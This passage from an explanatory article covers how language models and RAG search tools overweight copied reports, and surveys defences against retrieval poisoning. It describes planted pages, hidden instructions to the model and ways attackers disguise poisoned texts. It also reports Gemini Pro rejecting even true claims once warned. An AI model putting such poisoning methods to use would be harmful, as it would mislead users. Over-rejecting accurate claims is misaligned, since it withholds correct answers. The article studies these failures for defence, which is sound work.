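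The tool can avoid much of this drawback by reporting a weakly sourced claim together with its source, as Claude did with Volnoye. GDI does not object to answers that use state-aligned sites if the answers name the sites and make clear that no reputable outlet has confirmed the claim. To do this reliably, a tool has to detect when ten pages all repeat one ministry, which it can't do by scoring each website separately.

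## Tracing a claim back to its origin

Ten pages that repeat one ministry's announcement provide about as much evidence as the announcement alone. A reader or model that counts them as ten independent reports will be too confident in the claim, and the excess confidence can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of it is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three, so after *k* of them

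odds that the claim is true = (1/9) × 3ᵏ

Five independent reports give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If four of them copied the fifth without checking, *k* is 1 and the probability is 25%.

| Independent origins among the five reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

The reader sees five reports in every row. Without knowing who copied whom, they can't tell which row they are in.

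Real reports are often partly copied and partly independent. A newspaper that rings the airline before reprinting a story adds some evidence of its own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (November 2026) covers such cases by testing models at four levels of dependence, each with an exact correct answer to compare with the model's. Someone planting a story would publish it whether or not it was true, so neither their report nor 500 copies of it should change the odds from 1 to 9.

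### Three outlets, one report

Models handle copied reports badly even when they are told about the copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often models accepted a claim from news reports. Llama 3.2 never accepted it from a single report or from three copies in one outlet, but accepted it 71% of the time when the copies came from three outlets. For phi4, the rates were 21%, 62% and 90%, respectively. A chain of fake local newspapers likewise puts copies of a story under different outlet names.

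The researchers then added a note saying that the three reports had one source. Llama 3.2 still accepted the claim 74% of the time and phi4 82%. Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% when given one unlabelled report. Three copies of a report should count the same as one, so Gemini Pro should have stayed near 64%.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the decision came from a majority vote or from a judge model that could read the original material. Agents can word their explanations differently and still rely on the same unverified connection, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language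 Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a model family or a search index.

Another approach is to group records with a common source before the model reads them, so that extra copies don't add weight and the model doesn't have to decide whether to discount them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) does this, and it seems more promising than a warning note. But the paper supplies the information about which records share a source, and on the web somebody has to work that out.

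### Shared mistakes

Database researchers were working on this problem long before chatbots. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cited a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report that had spread across several sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presented a method for detecting, from the data alone, when one source had copied another.

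The method uses the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently. The paper's example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work, and only source 1 is right about everyone.

| Researcher | Right answer | Wrong answers, and the sources that gave them |
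|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley (source 2), Microsoft (source 5) |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | None |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T (source 2), BEA (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | University of Washington (sources 3, 4 and 5) |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong because sources 4 and 5 copied source 3. Sources 3 and 4 share three errors, which is stronger evidence of copying than three shared correct answers, which are all that sources 1 and 2 have in common. Counting sources 3, 4 and 5 as one vote gives the right answers for Dewitt and Halevy. It leaves a three-way tie on Carey, which the method breaks by giving more weight to source 1 for its better record.

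Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose the initial chance that one of two sites copies the other is 20%, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the original. Each site gets a fifth of its own entries wrong, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. In Dong and colleagues' formula, each shared right answer then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared wrong answer by about 40, and each disagreement by 0.2. If the two sites agree on five facts, all correct, the chance that one copies the other is 38%. If one of the five shared answers is wrong, the chance is 95%.

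Finding the copiers requires knowing which claims are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. The method therefore starts with a guess about who copied, takes a vote in which suspected copies count for less, and uses the result to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the answers settle. If copying is nearly certain, five sources that give the same answer together count as about 1.25 votes.

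Dong and colleagues tried discounting copied answers in the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Simple voting, which picks the most common list, was right for 71% of them. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%.

News is harder to trace than book catalogues, because one story contains few facts to compare. A search company could instead compare two sites over months of articles. Odd mistakes that both sites make would help most. If another site called Catherine Colonna "The Column", as the French Pravda site did, the two would almost certainly have a common origin.

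The researchers also tested how well the method resists deliberate falsification by adding falsifiers to a simulation with 25 other sources. A thousand falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not change a single fact. But six were enough to change one when each copied only half of its entries and filled in the rest at random, and four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else. Changing five facts in that last way took more than 700 falsifiers.

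Tracing a claim back to its origin would probably make it easy to catch a network like Pravda, which republishes everything. A few fake local newspapers would be much harder to catch if they ran different, mostly accurate articles and shared only one lie, and AI has made such articles easy to write.

### A citation graph for retrieved pages

Besides comparing facts across pages, a search tool could draw a citation graph, with an arrow from each page to the page that supplied its claim. The pages with no outgoing arrows are the apparent origins, and their number is the *k* in the formula above. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Rahadi, 2026) proposes estimating such a graph, counting the effective number of independent sources and discounting clusters of copies.

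Here is an invented example. A search about the capture of a village returns eight pages:

- a ministry's statement, published at 9:00
- reports by two state news agencies half an hour later, both crediting the ministry
- three word-for-word translations of one agency's report, on sites that share a server
- a blog post that credits nobody but misspells the village's name as the agency did
- a local reporter's interview with two residents

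Eight independent reports would raise the probability from 10% to 99.9%. But the graph has only two origins, the ministry and the local reporter, so the formula gives 50%. Even 50% is too high if the ministry would have made the announcement whether or not the claim was true.

The example uses four kinds of evidence, and each can mislead. Text overlap picks up copies and light rewrites, but it also picks up independent reports that quote the same press conference. Timestamps help show who came first, though a site can backdate a page. Links and credits are the most direct evidence, but a planted page can credit an outlet that never ran the story, as the video imitating *Le Point* did. Common ownership shows up in shared servers and page templates, which is how VIGINUM connected the Pravda sites, but an operator can hide it by paying for separate hosting.

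The origin may also be missing from the search results. It could be a Telegram post or a page that its author has since deleted. The oldest page in the graph would then only look like the origin, and the tool would have to keep searching for earlier sources, which would make every question slower and more expensive to answer.

Finding a single origin doesn't prove a claim false. Many true stories begin with one witness, and a graph can't show whether that witness is honest.

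### Voting among pages

Most of the technical defences for RAG compare the answers that the retrieved pages support and choose the one with more pages behind it, without tracing any claim to its origin. This works only while the planted pages are a minority of those retrieved.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each page, so a bad page can spoil only one answer. A program then extracts keywords from the answers, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without rereading the pages. If nine pages name Everest as the highest mountain and a planted one names Fuji, "Fuji" appears in one answer out of ten. The usual threshold for ten answers is two, so the program drops "Fuji".

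This design allows a mathematical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, if the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has pages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For open questions, a program goes through every set of keywords the attacker could cause to survive and checks that the model still answers correctly with each one.

With RobustRAG, Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer at least 38% of a set of news questions correctly when one page in ten was bad, whatever that page contained. Under a PoisonedRAG-type attack, it answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, compared with 16% and 80% without the defence. The guaranteed share fell as the number of bad pages rose, reaching zero at five in ten. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

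Reducing answers to keywords loses a lot of information when the answers are long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead. It also gets a separate answer from each page, then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages that contains no such pair, with ties going to higher-ranked pages, and the first model writes the final answer from that set.

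One test of ReliabilityRAG used ten pages, one of which contained hidden instructions to the model. When that page came first in the results, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions was 31% without a defence and 60% with ReliabilityRAG, compared with about 66% when there was no attack. Also without an attack, biographies written with ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, and those written with RobustRAG scored 61.

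The proof behind ReliabilityRAG assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are bad. If the second model made no mistakes about contradictions, the method would be safe with any minority of bad pages. The proof also requires a lower rate of false alarms as the number of pages grows. With eight honest pages, the second model must wrongly flag a contradiction in fewer than one pair in 16, and with 40, in fewer than one in 80. This could be a problem for breaking news, because honest reports of a disaster often give different death tolls in the first hours, while copies of a planted story all match.

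The standard test for a newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), poisons up to 20% of the retrieved texts. It retrieves eight texts and rounds down, so at most one is poisoned. In PoisonedRAG, false texts often made up nearly all of the retrieved results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RobustRAG fails once more than half of the retrieved texts are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that if the useful honest pages don't outnumber the malicious ones, even a human could not answer accurately from the pages alone.

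The word "useful" matters a great deal in that condition because RobustRAG and the tests by Shen and colleagues both set aside pages from which the model answers "I don't know". If someone plants a story about a minister, most honest pages about the minister won't mention it, so they aren't counted in the vote. The table shows three possible sets of ten retrieved pages, assuming all the denials are independent.

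| Retrieved pages | Vote if every page counts | Vote if every origin counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planted, 9 denials | 9–1 against the story | 9–1 against the story |
| 3 planted copies, 2 denials, 5 that don't mention it | 3–2 for the story | 2–1 against the story |
| 3 planted copies, 7 that don't mention it | 3–0 for the story | 1–0 for the story |

In the second row, the planted pages win although they are only three of the ten. ReliabilityRAG would choose them because they form the largest set without a contradiction. RobustRAG's threshold would drop to a single answer, so it would keep keywords from both sides and the model would have to choose between them. If the system recognised the copies, the planted pages would lose.

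The third row is a data void, where no way of counting helps. The most the tool can do there is show the user that the story has one source and identify that source.

### Rating sources by cross-checking

A vote can also give more weight to sources with a good record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate that record without human fact-checkers. Their system asks every source a set of test questions and takes a vote on each. It scores each source by how often its answers matched the winning ones, ignoring questions the source didn't cover. It then repeats the voting and scoring, weighting each vote by the latest scores, until the scores stop changing.

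In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, while a third, with a reliability of 0.89, gave November 2017. The system correctly chose 2017, where a simple majority would have chosen 2018. The team also applied the method to claims by real people, using Google News to cross-check them. The method estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to human fact-checkers. It did less well on an account that posts breaking news, because there were fewer reports to check the posts against.

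In simulations with nine sources, the method did much better than simple voting when most of the sources were unreliable. Copying is a more serious problem for it, since sites that copy one another agree and may therefore earn high scores. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote. On the real bookstore data, ignoring copying did less harm, and estimating accuracy still helped.

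Someone planning to plant a false story can also earn a good score by first publishing accurate ones. Hwang and colleagues calculate their scores in advance, so a site that was accurate until yesterday keeps its high weight today, even if someone has hacked it.

### From a wrong answer back to the page

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that starts from a wrong answer reported by a user and looks for the texts that caused it.

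1. The system runs the user's question again and retrieves the top five texts.
2. It asks a language model whether each text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. It removes the texts that do, and retrieves replacements from further down the list.
4. It stops when it has five texts that the model considers harmless.

RAGForensics classified at least 97% of texts correctly in the main tests, and it still worked when the attacker had planted 40 texts per question. The planted texts don't have to be a minority, because the method relies on a user's report of which answer is wrong, not on how many texts support each answer.

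*Who Taught the Lie?*, which shares several authors with the RAGForensics paper, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the answer. The earlier paper had tested two disguises, including inserting the correct answer into the false text, and found that neither defeated the system. The newer paper's system, RAGOrigin, averages three scores: how closely a text matches the question in the search, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It then splits the texts into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

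Both systems depend on somebody noticing the error. A reader who believes a planted story has no reason to report it, so the first report may come from the person the story accuses. RAGOrigin also relies on users to report honestly. A government could report a true answer about itself as false, and the system would find the accurate pages behind that answer and label them as poisoned. Before removing anything, a search company would need a person, or at least an independent check, to confirm that the answer was wrong.

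These systems also trace a claim only as far as the page the model read. For the Azerbaijani site that reposted an RT article, they could identify the Azerbaijani page but not RT. Traceback therefore helps clean an index, but somebody still has to follow the claim from page to page to find out who started it.

### Going upstream

Fact-checkers already trace claims to their origin by hand. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, teaches students a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. In the Cargolux case, the last step would have led from two newspapers to one screenshot, and then to the flight history that disproved the story.

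A second look at the evidence, which Caulfield recommended to Huo, can correct a chatbot's careless first answer. It probably helps less when every page the chatbot found repeats the same source, because a second summary of those pages contains no new evidence. In that case it makes more sense to ask who reported the claim first and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

Some tools already do part of this without being asked. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Claude's answer about Volnoye traced every report to one ministry. It also gave readers a list they could check of the sources where it had looked for confirmation and found none, including Ukrainian officials and two groups that monitor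 the front line.

Naming a claim's origin isn't enough if the origin doesn't affect the answer's conclusion. In one of the answers that the Global Disinformation Index collected, Mistral also named the Russian defence ministry as its source for the claim about Volnoye. But the answer began with "Yes" and added no caveat. A reader could learn where the claim came from and still believe that somebody had confirmed it.

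These answers are encouraging, but neither test shows how often a tool identifies a claim's true origin. To measure that, a tester would need stories whose path from page to page is already known, such as those Storm-1516 planted. The tester would then check how far back each tool traced the story and whether it counted copies as confirmation. The experiments on copies and groups of records mostly test the next step, in which the model already has the sources.

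Publishers could make tracing easier by signing their work. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing who made the file and how it has changed. If someone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

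Signatures would help most against impersonation. If *Le Point* signed all its videos, a search tool could treat an unsigned video with its logo as suspect. But platforms often strip signatures from uploaded files, and many honest publishers don't sign anything, so a missing signature means little by itself. A valid signature proves who published something, not whether it is true. If the Russian defence ministry signed its announcement about Volnoye, the signature would confirm only that the ministry had made it.
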